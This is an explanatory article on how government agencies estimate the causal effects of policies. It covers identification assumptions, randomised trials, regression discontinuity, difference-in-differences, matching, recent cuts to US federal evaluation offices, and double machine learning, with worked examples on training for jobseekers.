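# Causal analysis and machine learning in government policy evaluation, and the role of human judgement

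## What a causal question about policy asks, and why the answer cannot be checked directly

Causal analysis in policy evaluation uses data to estimate what a government policy changed. An employment agency may want to know how many extra jobseekers found work because of a training course, and a health ministry may want to know how many hospital admissions a home-visiting scheme prevented. Analysts have long answered such questions with experiments and with statistical comparisons between people who did and did not receive the policy. Many now also use machine learning, which fits flexible patterns to data instead of a formula the analyst chooses beforehand. They often use it to find out whether a policy works better for some kinds of people than for others. Every stage involves human judgement. Analysts choose the comparison, reviewers check the analysis before anyone uses it, and officials,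 from caseworkers to senior policymakers, act on the result.

British departments use the UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), which divides evaluation into process (whether officials delivered the policy as planned), impact, and value for money. An impact evaluation tests what changed, by how much, and how much of the change the policy caused. A department can measure the change, but working out how much of it the policy caused is harder, because that depends on what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe.

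### Counting, forecasting and causal questions

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, the last of which includes causal inference. An employment agency can use a simple count to describe what share of its jobseekers found work last year. To predict which of this month's claimants will still be out of work next spring, it needs a rule that maps facts known today onto a later outcome. If it asks how many more would find work if it paid for training, it is comparing next spring with the training to next spring without it, and only one of these will happen.

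Many policy decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a policymaker in a drought who must decide whether to invest in a rain dance with another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella decision depends only on how likely rain is, while the rain dance decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

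Agencies make mistakes when they use a predictive method to answer a causal question. IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* lists this confusion among the drawbacks of machine learning in policy analysis. Hernán and colleagues note that a past hospital stay may help predict which heart failure patients will die within five years, but nobody concludes that hospitals should stop admitting them.

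### Potential outcomes and the levels of effect

The standard notation gives every person two outcomes. Suppose the outcome is a job within six months, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write $Y_i(1)$ for what happens to jobseeker $i$ if the agency trains her and $Y_i(0)$ for what happens if it does not. These are her potential outcomes, and the causal effect of training on her is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

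If she takes the course, the agency's files will show $Y_i(1)$, but no file will ever contain the counterfactual, $Y_i(0)$. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also addressed the objection that people seem to see causal effects all the time. Someone who flicks a light switch sees a dark room and then a lit one, and assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption is nearly always safe, but it isn't safe to assume that a jobseeker would have stayed out of work without the course, since plenty of people find work in any given month without help.

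The statistical solution Holland describes is to estimate the average effect instead of each person's effect, $\tau_i$. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so $E[Y(1)-Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$. Data on trained people can provide evidence about the first term, and data on untrained people about the second.

Evaluators report such averages at several levels of detail. In the notation of Lechner and Mareckova (2022), in *Modified Causal Forest*, simplified to a single programme, these are:

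$$\text{average effect} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$$

$$\text{group effect} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid Z=z]$$

$$\text{individualised effect} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$$

Here $Z$ is a characteristic that the analyst picks in advance, such as sex or age band, and $X$ is the full set of recorded characteristics. Averaging the individualised effects over the women in a population gives the group effect for women, and averaging them over everyone gives the average effect. The average effect among participants can differ from the average among everyone eligible, because participants are a different mix of people.

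*A Practical Guide to Implement Modified Causal Forests in Estimating Causal Impacts* (2026) shows all of these using synthetic data on 4,251 trainees and 9,377 comparison cases. It is a set of workshop slides from the Evaluation Directorate of Canada's federal employment department. The estimated average effect of training on quarterly earnings after six years is 723 across everyone, 662 across trainees and 1,228 across female trainees. The individualised estimates are positive for 83% of trainees and negative for the other 17%, whom the slides describe as worse off.

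That last reading goes too far, even if every estimate is accurate, because an individualised effect is still an average over people who share the same recorded characteristics but may respond differently. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives an example in which the individualised effect is exactly 1 for every person, but each person's own effect also depends on a trait missing from the data. Its numbers imply that the treatment harms roughly 36% of people, even though everyone's individualised effect is positive. Similarly, if 60 out of 100 similar people would find work without training and 70 with it, the course may help ten people and hurt nobody, or it may help 40 and hurt 30. Both possibilities would produce the same data, even in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the course.

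An average effect also has to be defined for a particular time. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, note that a person's response can vary from one run of a study to the next, and that tests and surveys measure outcomes with error. They find that whether a policy helped or harmed the same person or sample can depend on which sources of variation the effect is defined over, even with data from an ideal randomised trial. An agency deciding whether to extend a new curriculum, for example, needs to know whether it would help similar pupils in later years, which is a different question from whether it helped last year's pupils.

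### A worked example with 1,000 jobseekers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 jobseekers, 500 have worked recently and 500 have not. Without training, 60% of those with recent work and 20% of the others would find jobs. Training raises each rate by 10 percentage points. Caseworkers have 500 training places and give most of them to jobseekers who seem to need help, so 400 go to people without recent work and 100 to people with it.

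| | Trained | Of whom found work | Untrained | Of whom found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work | 100 | 70 (70%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| No recent work | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 190 (38%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

The bottom row gives the naive estimate, which is 38% minus 52%, or −14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −20 to −8. An analyst who relied on this estimate alone would report a statistically significant finding that the course harms people's chances, when its true effect is +10 points.

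This result arose because the caseworkers sensibly picked people who were less likely to find work. Without training, 28% of the people they picked would have found work, against 52% of those they passed over. The trained group started 24 points behind, and the course closed 10 points of that gap. Recent employment is a confounder because it influences both who gets the course and who finds a job.

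Comparing like with like removes the distortion. Within each row of the table the trained do 10 points better than the untrained, and since the two groups are the same size, the average effect is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$ points. Written generally, with $D=1$ for trained people, the calculation is

$$\sum_x P(X=x)\,\big\{E[Y\mid D=1,X=x]-E[Y\mid D=0,X=x]\big\}.$$

An agency can compute every term in that formula from its records. Whether the result equals the average effect depends on identification assumptions, which are claims about how the data arose that usually cannot be proved from the data alone. The main assumption is that, among people with the same $X$, who gets trained is unrelated to how they would fare with or without the course. This is called conditional independence, unconfoundedness or ignorability. The formula also requires that one person's training does not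 affect other people's outcomes. If trained jobseekers take vacancies that untrained ones would have filled, the outcomes of the untrained no longer show what would have happened without the course.

The overlap assumption, $0 < P(D=1\mid X=x) < 1$, requires every relevant type of person to appear both with and without the policy. The example satisfies it, since caseworkers trained 20% of one group and 80% of the other. If they had trained all 500 people without recent work and nobody else, neither row would have both trained and untrained people to compare, and any estimate would rely on extrapolation. A reviewer can look for this problem in the data, which makes overlap easier to deal with than the other assumptions.

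Adjusting for every variable in the file can introduce bias. Hernán and colleagues discuss maternal smoking and infant death, where birthweight is associated with both and so looks like a confounder. But smoking lowers birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers, so adjusting for birthweight can make smoking look protective. An algorithm that picks variables purely by their associations can make the same mistake, because avoiding it requires knowing which variables cause which.

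### When the file omits recent work

Suppose the agency never recorded recent work, so its data consist only of the bottom row of the table. Suppose also that a second agency has 1,000 jobseekers who are all alike, and that its course cuts each one's chance of finding work from 52% to 38%. Its records would look exactly like the first agency's. The true effect is plus 10 points at the first agency and minus 14 at the second, but any program that reads the records must produce the same estimate for both.

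Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that if two states of the world generate the same distribution of data at every sample size but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimator can converge on the truth in both. The proof places an interval around each true value, narrow enough that the two do not touch (here, anything under 12 points either side). An estimator that converges on the truth in both worlds must fall in the first interval with probability approaching 1 in the first world, and in the second interval with probability approaching 1 in the second. But the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimates do too. Since no estimate can fall in both intervals, the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and so cannot both approach 1.

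More records of the same kind do not help, and neither does a more capable AI system. Sosa and Betancourt list five things that can: new information from the design, stronger assumptions, outside evidence, a different target, or a range instead of a single number. If we use only the bottom row and assume only that jobseekers do not affect one another, the average effect could be anywhere from minus 57 to plus 43 points. The data support that range, but it is too wide to be much use to a minister.

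### Precise and wrong

The distance between an estimate and the truth has two parts. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate, $\theta$ the value that the same comparison would settle on with unlimited data, and $\tau$ the true effect. Then

$$\hat\theta - \tau = (\hat\theta - \theta) + (\theta - \tau).$$

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from a limited sample. The second is the identification error, which comes from a comparison that measures the wrong thing. In the naive comparison, $\theta$ is $-14$ and $\tau$ is $+10$, so the identification error is $-24$ points.

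The usual confidence interval covers only the first bracket. If the agency had data on 100,000 jobseekers in the same proportions, the naive interval would shrink to between minus 14.6 and minus 13.4. That would be far more precise, but the estimate would be just as wrong. The correct within-group estimate for the original 1,000 people has an interval of about plus 3 to plus 17, slightly wider than the naive interval for the same people. A reviewer who judged the two estimates by the width of their intervals would choose the one with the wrong sign.

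### Scoring a forecast and reviewing a causal estimate

An agency that forecasts which claimants will be out of work in a year can wait a year and count its errors. Susan Athey, an economist who helped develop causal machine learning, argues in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that in a stable environment it hardly matters how a prediction algorithm works, because users can measure its accuracy on test data. She says people without much expertise can therefore use one with confidence.

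Wager and Athey (2017), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, call direct evaluation of causal estimates on test data "in general impossible", because the data include only one of each person's two potential outcomes. Indirect checks exist, but they rely on further estimates of the effects or of each person's chance of treatment, which can also be wrong.

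Accurate forecasts can make a bad causal estimate look more credible. In the earlier example, the agency has no record of applicants' recent work. A model that predicts a job for 38% of trained people and 52% of untrained people will still be right on average next year, as long as similar people apply and caseworkers keep choosing in the same way. But if the agency reads the gap as the course's effect and scraps the course, it will expect 52% of everyone to find work. Only 40% will, down from 45% before. The shortfall would give the agency reason to doubt its estimate, but a weak labour market could also explain it, and ruling that out takes another causal analysis.

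Researchers can measure the error in causal estimates in simulations because they generate both potential outcomes themselves. Vegetabile simulated 1,000 datasets of 2,500 people each. When the recorded variables covered everything that affected treatment, the average squared error of the individualised estimates was 0.02 or less. When an unrecorded variable also affected treatment, the error rose to about 5.7, even though he had used the correct form of model. An agency with real records could not compute either figure. It can sometimes run a randomised trial and compare the results, which is a much stronger check, but this still only compares one estimate with another and provides little information about any single person.

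Reviewers therefore have to examine the assumptions and procedure behind a causal estimate. The Canadian slides, for example, state that conditional independence holds because the data, a file of 82 variables, include many personal characteristics and a labour market history. Having that many variables makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't establish it. In the jobseeker example, one missing variable changed the estimate by 24 points, and the quickest way to discover the omission would be to ask a caseworker how she chose people for the course.

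## How agencies turn a policy question into a research design

Evaluators choose a research design largely according to how people come to receive the policy. If a lottery decides, they can compare winners with losers, but if caseworkers decide, they have to find out what the caseworkers base their decisions on. Either approach is much easier to arrange before the policy starts. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* warns that small changes to a policy's roll-out, such as the order in which areas join, can determine whether an evaluation is able to answer its main questions.

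### From a decision to a question that data can answer

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to go on paying for the training course in the jobseeker example. "Does the course work?" is too loose for an analyst to answer. The UK Government recommends a checklist called PICOT, which stands for population, intervention, control group, outcome and time period. For the course, an analyst might fill it in like this:

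| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | People who have claimed unemployment benefit for at least three months |
| Intervention | The offer of a place on a 12-week course |
| Control group | Similar claimants who get the usual help but no offer |
| Outcome | In paid work, according to tax records |
| Time period | Six months after the offer |

Every row affects the answer. People on a 12-week course have less time to look for work, so an evaluation that stops after three months might find that the course reduced employment even if it raises employment later. Being offered a place also differs from attending, because some people will turn the offer down.

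The evaluator then sets out a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the policy should produce the outcome and what must be true for each step to happen. For the course to work, employers must value the skills it teaches and there must be vacancies. She also finds out which records contain the outcome and whether she can get them before the ministry decides.

Next she works out how many people the trial needs. In the jobseeker example, 40% would find work without the course and 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 385 people in each group. If the true effect were 5 percentage points, it would need about 1,530 in each.

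The evaluator writes down her assumptions and planned analysis before seeing any outcomes. Publishing that plan in advance, known as pre-registration, makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives a flattering result. The UK Government allows evaluators to change a plan as long as they explain what they changed and why.

The same guidance has a flowchart for choosing a design, which starts with whether the agency can assign people or places at random. If it can't, the evaluator looks for a cut-off that determines who gets the policy, for data from before and after the policy began on both those who got it and those who didn't, or for detailed records of what influenced participation. The guidance also suggests consulting people outside the analytical team, who may know better which assumptions are plausible. If nothing on the chart fits, theory-based methods can examine whether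 the policy contributed to a change, but they don't give a precise estimate of its size.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the offer. Write $D=1$ for people with an offer and $D=0$ for people without one. The identification assumption is that the offer is unrelated to either potential outcome:

$$\big(Y(0),Y(1)\big)\perp D.$$

The people without an offer therefore show what would have happened to the others without one, and the average effect of the offer is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The agency can make the identification assumption true by running the lottery properly, whereas evaluators using other designs have to argue for it.

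The US Department of Labor sponsored a trial of this kind in the 1990s for Job Corps, a mostly residential training programme for disadvantaged young people. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) reported on about 15,400 applicants. In the fourth year, the group with access to the programme earned about $16 a week more than the control group. Only 73% of the group with access had enrolled, and a few members of the control group had also enrolled. Dividing the $16 by the difference in enrolment rates between the groups gives a gain of about $22 a week per participant, or roughly 12%. This calculation assumes that access did not affect the earnings of people whose enrolment it did not change.

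The researchers also had nine years of tax data, in which the earnings gains faded for everyone except the oldest participants. The lottery allowed an equally sound comparison in year four and year nine, but a ministry that saw only the year-four result would have overestimated the programme's return on investment.

Even when a lottery decides who gets training, trained jobseekers can take vacancies that the control group would have filled, which exaggerates the benefit. Randomising whole towns largely avoids this problem, but it requires a larger sample than randomising individuals, because residents of one town tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 jobseekers per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the sample has to be $1+(20-1)\times 0.05=1.95$ times as large.

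*The Application of Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Designs in Federal Government Program Evaluation* (Smith, Handouyahia and colleagues, 2024), by evaluators at Canada's federal employment department, lists other obstacles: ethical concerns, the timing of a programme's roll-out, and results that may not apply elsewhere. Software cannot judge how well results will carry over to other settings. A course that works when hand-picked instructors teach it in six volunteer towns may do much less for the country as a whole, and judging how much less requires knowledge of the instructors and the towns.

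### Regression discontinuity

Agencies often ration a policy by score. Suppose the employment agency offers training to everyone who scores 60 or more on an assessment of need. People at 59 and 60 are nearly alike, yet only the second group gets an offer. Regression discontinuity compares outcomes on either side of the cut-off $c$. With $S$ as the score, the effect at the cut-off is

$$\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid S=s].$$

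The identification assumption is that average potential outcomes change smoothly with the score as it passes the cut-off. Any jump in average outcomes at the cut-off must then come from the policy. Analysts have to choose how wide a band of scores around 60 to include. A narrow band keeps the two groups similar but leaves fewer people to compare, so good studies report results for several bands.

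The US Institute of Education Sciences, the education department's research arm, used this design to evaluate Reading First, a federal grant programme for early reading. Many districts had rated schools numerically and funded those on one side of a cut-off. The *Reading First Impact Study Final Report* (Gamse, Jacob and colleagues, 2008) covered 248 schools in 13 states, and for most of them such a cut-off had determined whether they were funded. Teachers in funded schools spent more time on the recommended kinds of reading instruction in grades one and two, but the study found no statistically significant effect on reading comprehension in grades one to three.

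That finding applies most directly to schools near the cut-offs. The neediest schools may have gained more or less than those schools did. A ministry therefore has the evidence it needs to decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but it would have to extrapolate to decide whether to abolish the programme. The design is also well suited to estimating the effect of extending unemployment benefits at the margin, a use that Smith and colleagues describe.

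The design fails if people can manipulate the scores. A caseworker who knows the cut-off may turn a 58 into a 61 for a jobseeker she thinks will make good use of the course. Software can detect a suspicious cluster of scores just above 60, but it can't discover whether another scheme uses the same cut-off, so someone who knows the office's rules has to check. If everyone above 60 also gets a personal adviser, for example, the jump measures the combined effect of both policies.

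### Difference-in-differences

When a policy starts in one region and not in another, evaluators can compare the changes in the two regions:

$$\big(\bar Y_{A,\text{after}}-\bar Y_{A,\text{before}}\big)-\big(\bar Y_{B,\text{after}}-\bar Y_{B,\text{before}}\big).$$

Region $A$ has the policy and region $B$ doesn't. The two may start at different levels, since subtracting the change in $B$ from the change in $A$ removes any constant gap between them. The identification assumption, usually called parallel trends, is that without the policy the average outcome in $A$ would have changed by the same amount as in $B$. The policy must also have had no effect before it started, as it could if employers expected it and acted early.

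New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. For *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the increase. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose by 0.59 in New Jersey (from 20.44 to 21.03) and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania (from 23.33 to 21.17). The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, about 2.8 extra workers per restaurant.

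Most of that estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. The estimate is right if New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have shed staff in the same way, but if their staffing would have held steady, the effect was closer to 0.6. The study had only one survey before the change and one after, so it couldn't show whether employment in the two areas had followed similar trends in earlier years.

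The estimate also depended on the source of the outcome data. Neumark and Wascher (2000) used payroll records from restaurants and estimated that employment had fallen in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied the same year using official employment records, and found either no effect or a small positive one.

Evaluators who have several years of data from before the policy can plot both regions and check whether they moved in parallel. That helps, but it can't prove the assumption that they would have continued to do so without the policy. Two regions may track each other for ten years until a car plant closes in one of them in the month the policy begins. Whether they would have stayed parallel is a judgement about their economies, and local officials may be better placed to make it than the analyst.

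### Adjustment for recorded characteristics

Often the only evidence is records of who took part and who did not, with no lottery, cut-off or untouched region to use. Evaluators then compare participants with non-participants who had similar characteristics. In propensity score matching, a common version, the analyst uses the recorded characteristics to estimate each person's probability of taking part, $e(x)=P(D=1\mid X=x)$. The analyst pairs each participant with one or more non-participants who had nearly the same probability, checks that the matched groups are similar in characteristics such as age and work history, and then compares outcomes. The identification assumption is conditional independence, so the comparison is biased if an unrecorded characteristic affected both participation and the outcome.

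Canada uses this approach on a large scale. Its federal government pays provinces and territories to run employment programmes, and the federal employment department evaluates the largest funding stream by comparing participants with similar non-participants. The OECD's *Assessing Canada's System of Impact Evaluation of Active Labour Market Policies* reports that the estimated effect of skills training on employment ranges from 2 to 10 percentage points across provinces and territories. This range is wider than the gap between the national average effects of different programme types.

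The OECD explains that the analysis could not show how much of the difference between provinces came from how they ran the training, from who was eligible, or from local labour markets. A province may have had a small effect because its trainees already had good prospects, so these results alone don't justify telling the province at 2 points to copy the one at 10. The design compares trainees with non-trainees, and finding out which province delivers training best would require a separate comparison.

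Smith and colleagues describe combining matching with difference-in-differences. This accounts for unrecorded differences between groups that stay constant over time, such as one group always being more motivated, but not those that change. For example, people often enter training just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low and likely to recover anyway. If the people they are matched with had not lost a job too, the analyst may wrongly credit the training with the recovery.

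Matching also requires deciding whom to leave out. If some participants have no close match, the evaluator can keep them and rely on poor comparisons, or drop them and change the population under study. An estimate that excludes the most disadvantaged trainees may be more credible but no longer answer the ministry's question. Software can apply either rule, but the evaluator has to judge which one suits the policy decision.

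### Records that don't connect

All four designs depend on records, usually from more than one agency. The employment service has records of who took the course, and the tax authority has records of who found work. If both use the same personal identification number, linking their files is fairly simple. Otherwise analysts have to match people by details such as name and date of birth, and some matches will be missing or wrong.

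France collects detailed files on pupils, employees and taxpayers but, unlike the Nordic countries, has no common identifier that makes them easy to join. The technology outlet Alliancy's *L'IA promet d'accélérer l'évaluation des réformes, les données françaises freinent encore* reports on a November 2026 conference where researchers described a trial of employment support in about 300 vocational schools. The trial began in 2020 with random assignment of schools, and the government extended the scheme nationally in 2025. The researchers were still waiting for data on the careers of pupils who had left school in 2023. Pierre Cahuc, an economist who works on the evaluation, said he had spent dozens of hours trying to establish how well the records had been matched.

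Errors in linking records can distort the results of even a perfect trial. Suppose training raises the share of people in work from 40% to 50%, a true effect of 10 points, and analysts treat anyone missing from the tax file as out of work. If they link 95% of the trained group but only 85% of the untrained group, they will record 47.5% and 34% in work, and estimate an effect of 13.5 points. If instead they link 10% of each group to the wrong person at random, the estimate shrinks to about 9 points.

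Access to data also determines which designs an agency can use. Regression discontinuity needs the original scores, which an office may not keep. Difference-in-differences needs outcomes from before the policy, and matching needs long personal histories. When the OECD reviewed Canada's system, the government had not yet evaluated a second funding stream, worth CAD 720 million a year. The stream had begun only in 2017–18, and the department did not collate its participant data as it did for the main stream.

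AI tools may speed up checking links, but Alliancy notes that they don't remove the legal limits on access. Researchers can't freely send tax, school or health files to outside AI services. CompNet, a European network, works around one such barrier by running the same program inside each of eight countries and comparing only the aggregate results. Personal data therefore stays in its own country, but researchers can't match a person in one country with a similar person in another.

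### Rules and bodies that organise evaluation

The UK Government expects departments to evaluate all policies in proportion to their cost, risk and novelty, but evaluation is compulsory only in some cases, such as for regulations with a review clause. Since 1 April 2024, central departments have also had to enter all planned, live and completed evaluations in a Government Evaluation Registry, though each entry needs only minimal detail. Departments should complete and time-stamp a full plan before work begins. Publishing the plan is good practice but not strictly required. The registry makes it harder for an evaluation to disappear, but an outsider may still be unable to see whether the analysts changed their method partway through.

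The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, gives departments specialist support. The UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* notes that evaluation requirements for major projects now also appear in the guidance on Treasury spending approvals, so departments have a financial reason to take them seriously. The May 2026 revision of the *Magenta Book* added material on AI. According to the UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), human evaluators remain essential for designing the method, interpreting the findings and assuring quality.

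Canada's Policy on Results, which took effect in 2016, requires large departments to have a head of evaluation and a rolling five-year evaluation plan. Australia set up the Australian Centre for Evaluation inside its Treasury in 2023 to run evaluations with other departments and promote randomised trials.

In the United States, the main law is the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act. It requires large agencies to publish a learning agenda, which sets out the questions they want evidence on, and to designate an evaluation officer, a chief data officer and a statistical official. *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Ma, 2026) checked 24 agencies against five criteria on 27 October 2026. None met all five, and 12 of the 72 designated posts were vacant. Only ten agencies had a current learning agenda or its newer equivalent. The criteria concern documents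 and appointments, so an agency could meet all five and still run weak evaluations.

### US federal evaluation offices since 2025

The Trump administration has cut or reorganised two of the federal government's best-known evaluation offices. The larger cuts were at the Institute of Education Sciences, which ran the Reading First study. Its staff fell from 192 in January 2025 to 22 a year later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the cuts on 1 December 2026. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*, the institute also cancelled 108 contracts worth about $791 million and held no new research grant competitions for 17 months.

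News reports also give a much smaller figure for the contracts, $136 million. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* explains that this is the committed funding the institute withdrew from them. The institute has since recommitted money to 32 of the contracts, but some of those payments may be settlements rather than restarted work. The staff cuts cost an estimated $19 million and saved about $33 million in pay and benefits.

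The institute had critics before the cuts. The U.S. Department of Education called its research slow and disconnected from classrooms. Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) recounts that a reform report the department commissioned credited the institute with making education research more rigorous but found that too much of the work had gone unused. Those complaints might justify a different research programme, but the GAO found that officials could not explain what they planned to do instead. Education Week's *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (2026) quotes the department's reply, which described its later hiring as "disciplined, agile management". On 18 November a federal judge ruled against the plaintiffs who had challenged the cuts, but called the government's written record of its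 reasons "paper-thin".

The second office, the US health department's Office of Planning, Research and Evaluation, studies programmes for children and families. It had 120 federal staff and managed more than $150 million a year in grants and contracts. A memo of 10 February 2026 ordered the transfer of its research to three offices that run the programmes, according to Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, organised a letter from more than 130 organisations opposing the transfer. The health department did not respond to FedScoop's questions about the letter, according to *HHS Secretary Kennedy urged to halt restructuring of ACF research arm*.

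According to the memo, researchers do better work when they sit with the people who run a programme. The Data Foundation accepts that this has some basis, since programme staff know the subject and can help with design, but it objects to who gets the final say over methods and publication. For example, states that want an exemption from certain federal welfare rules must evaluate the results, and the research office used to review their evaluation plans. Under the memo, that review passes to officials who have an interest in approving the exemptions. Such an official could choose a weak comparison without falsifying anything. In September, LS (2026), a former head of the research office, wrote in *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted* that much of the federal system for studying programmes had gone.

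Federal personnel data don't identify programme evaluators separately, so the loss of evaluators across government is hard to count. Hart (2026), in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, counted staff in 97 occupations relevant to building and using evidence. Their number fell by 16.6% between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1% for the federal workforce as a whole, but the group had about 565,000 people at the start and extends far beyond evaluation. More specific evidence comes from the education institute. After telling the GAO that it lacked expertise in advanced statistical methods and modern data infrastructure, it rehired seven of the people it had laid off and, Education Week reports, advertised several of the jobs it had eliminated.

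## How machine learning estimates causal effects

The within-group comparison in the jobseeker example needed only two rows because recent work was the only characteristic that mattered. Real files have many more characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,048,576 types, most of which will contain nobody, so an analyst can't compare trained and untrained people within every type. She has to fill the gaps with a model. Traditionally she wrote the model's formula herself, assuming for instance that each extra year of age changes the chance of finding work by a fixed amount, and a wrong formula could make the adjustment inaccurate.

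Causal machine learning uses algorithms to learn the shape of the relationships between variables from the data. It still requires the same identification assumptions, which for the methods below are mostly conditional independence and overlap. Analysts also apply these methods to randomised trials, where random assignment has already dealt with confounding and the aim is to find out for whom the effects differ.

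### Double machine learning

An algorithm trained to predict who finds work often gives a poor estimate of the course's effect, even if the course is among its predictors. The analyst can switch a jobseeker from untrained to trained and see how the prediction changes, but such algorithms simplify in order to forecast well, which can distort that change. In the example, recent work shifts the job rate by 40 points and the course by only 10, so an algorithm could shrink or drop the smaller difference and still forecast almost as accurately.

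Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, uses algorithms only for two ordinary prediction tasks. It then estimates the effect from what the predictions miss:

1. Predict each person's outcome from her characteristics, leaving out whether she took the course. Call this $\hat m(X_i)$.
2. Predict her chance of taking the course from the same characteristics. This is the propensity score, $\hat e(X_i)$.
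3. Subtract each prediction from what actually happened, which leaves two residuals per person.
4. Estimate how strongly the outcome residuals rise with the training residuals.

Among the 500 jobseekers without recent work, the chance of training is 0.8 and 28% found work overall. A trained person therefore has a training residual of $1-0.8=0.2$, and an untrained person has one of $0-0.8=-0.8$. The full set looks like this:

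| | Training residual | Predicted job rate | Actual job rate | Average job residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent work, trained | +0.2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| No recent work, untrained | −0.8 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Recent work, trained | +0.8 | 0.62 | 0.70 | +0.08 |
| Recent work, untrained | −0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

In every row the job residual is a tenth of the training residual, so the estimated effect is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The general formula is

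$$\hat\tau=\frac{\sum_i\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)\big(D_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i\big(D_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

The analyst must not use a person's own record to fit the models that predict for that person. A flexible enough algorithm could reproduce every outcome in its data exactly, leaving residuals of zero and no relationship between them to estimate. In cross-fitting, the analyst avoids this by dividing the file into, say, five parts, fitting both models on four of them, predicting for the fifth, and repeating this for each part in turn until everyone has a prediction.

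The two models don't have to be very accurate. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) states that their typical errors only need to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of people, $n$, grows. The models can be less accurate than the final estimate because their errors are multiplied together in it. With 10,000 people, $n^{-1/4}$ is a tenth, and multiplying two errors of that size gives a hundredth, which is on the order of the sampling error of an average, $n^{-1/2}$.

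Modelling who gets treated matters most when a characteristic strongly affects treatment but only weakly predicts the outcome. Athey and Wager simulated such a case with 1,000 people and a treatment that had no effect. With a treatment model, they estimated an effect of 0.125, plus or minus 0.151, which is consistent with zero. Without one, they estimated 0.220, plus or minus 0.142, and would have wrongly reported an effect.

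The formula assumes that treatment has the same effect on everyone. If effects differ, it gives the most weight to groups whose chance of treatment is close to one half, so the result may not be the average effect a ministry asked for.

### The doubly robust score

A second estimator targets the average effect directly. It uses a model for the outcome with the policy, $\hat\mu_1(x)$, another for the outcome without it, $\hat\mu_0(x)$, and the propensity score. From these the analyst computes a score for each person:

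$$\hat\phi_i=\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{D_i\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_1(X_i)\big)}{\hat e(X_i)}-\frac{(1-D_i)\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\big)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}.$$

The first two terms give the effect that the outcome model predicts. The other two correct this estimate using the gap between this person's predicted and actual outcomes. Dividing by the chance of treatment scales the correction up so that the trained people represent everyone of their type.

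For jobseekers without recent work, $\hat\mu_1=0.3$, $\hat\mu_0=0.2$ and $\hat e=0.8$. A trained person who finds a job scores $0.1+0.7/0.8=0.975$, and one who doesn't scores $0.1-0.3/0.8=-0.275$.

| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, found work | 120 | 0.975 |
| Trained, did not | 280 | −0.275 |
| Untrained, found work | 20 | −3.9 |
| Untrained, did not | 80 | 1.1 |

The trained average is $0.3\times0.975+0.7\times(-0.275)=0.10$. The untrained also average 0.10, so the estimate for the whole group is 10 points. The scores are useful only as averages. No single score is anyone's causal effect, because an effect on having a job can only be −1, 0 or 1, and one of these scores is −3.9. The analyst can average the scores over any group. The mean score among women, for example, estimates the group effect for women.

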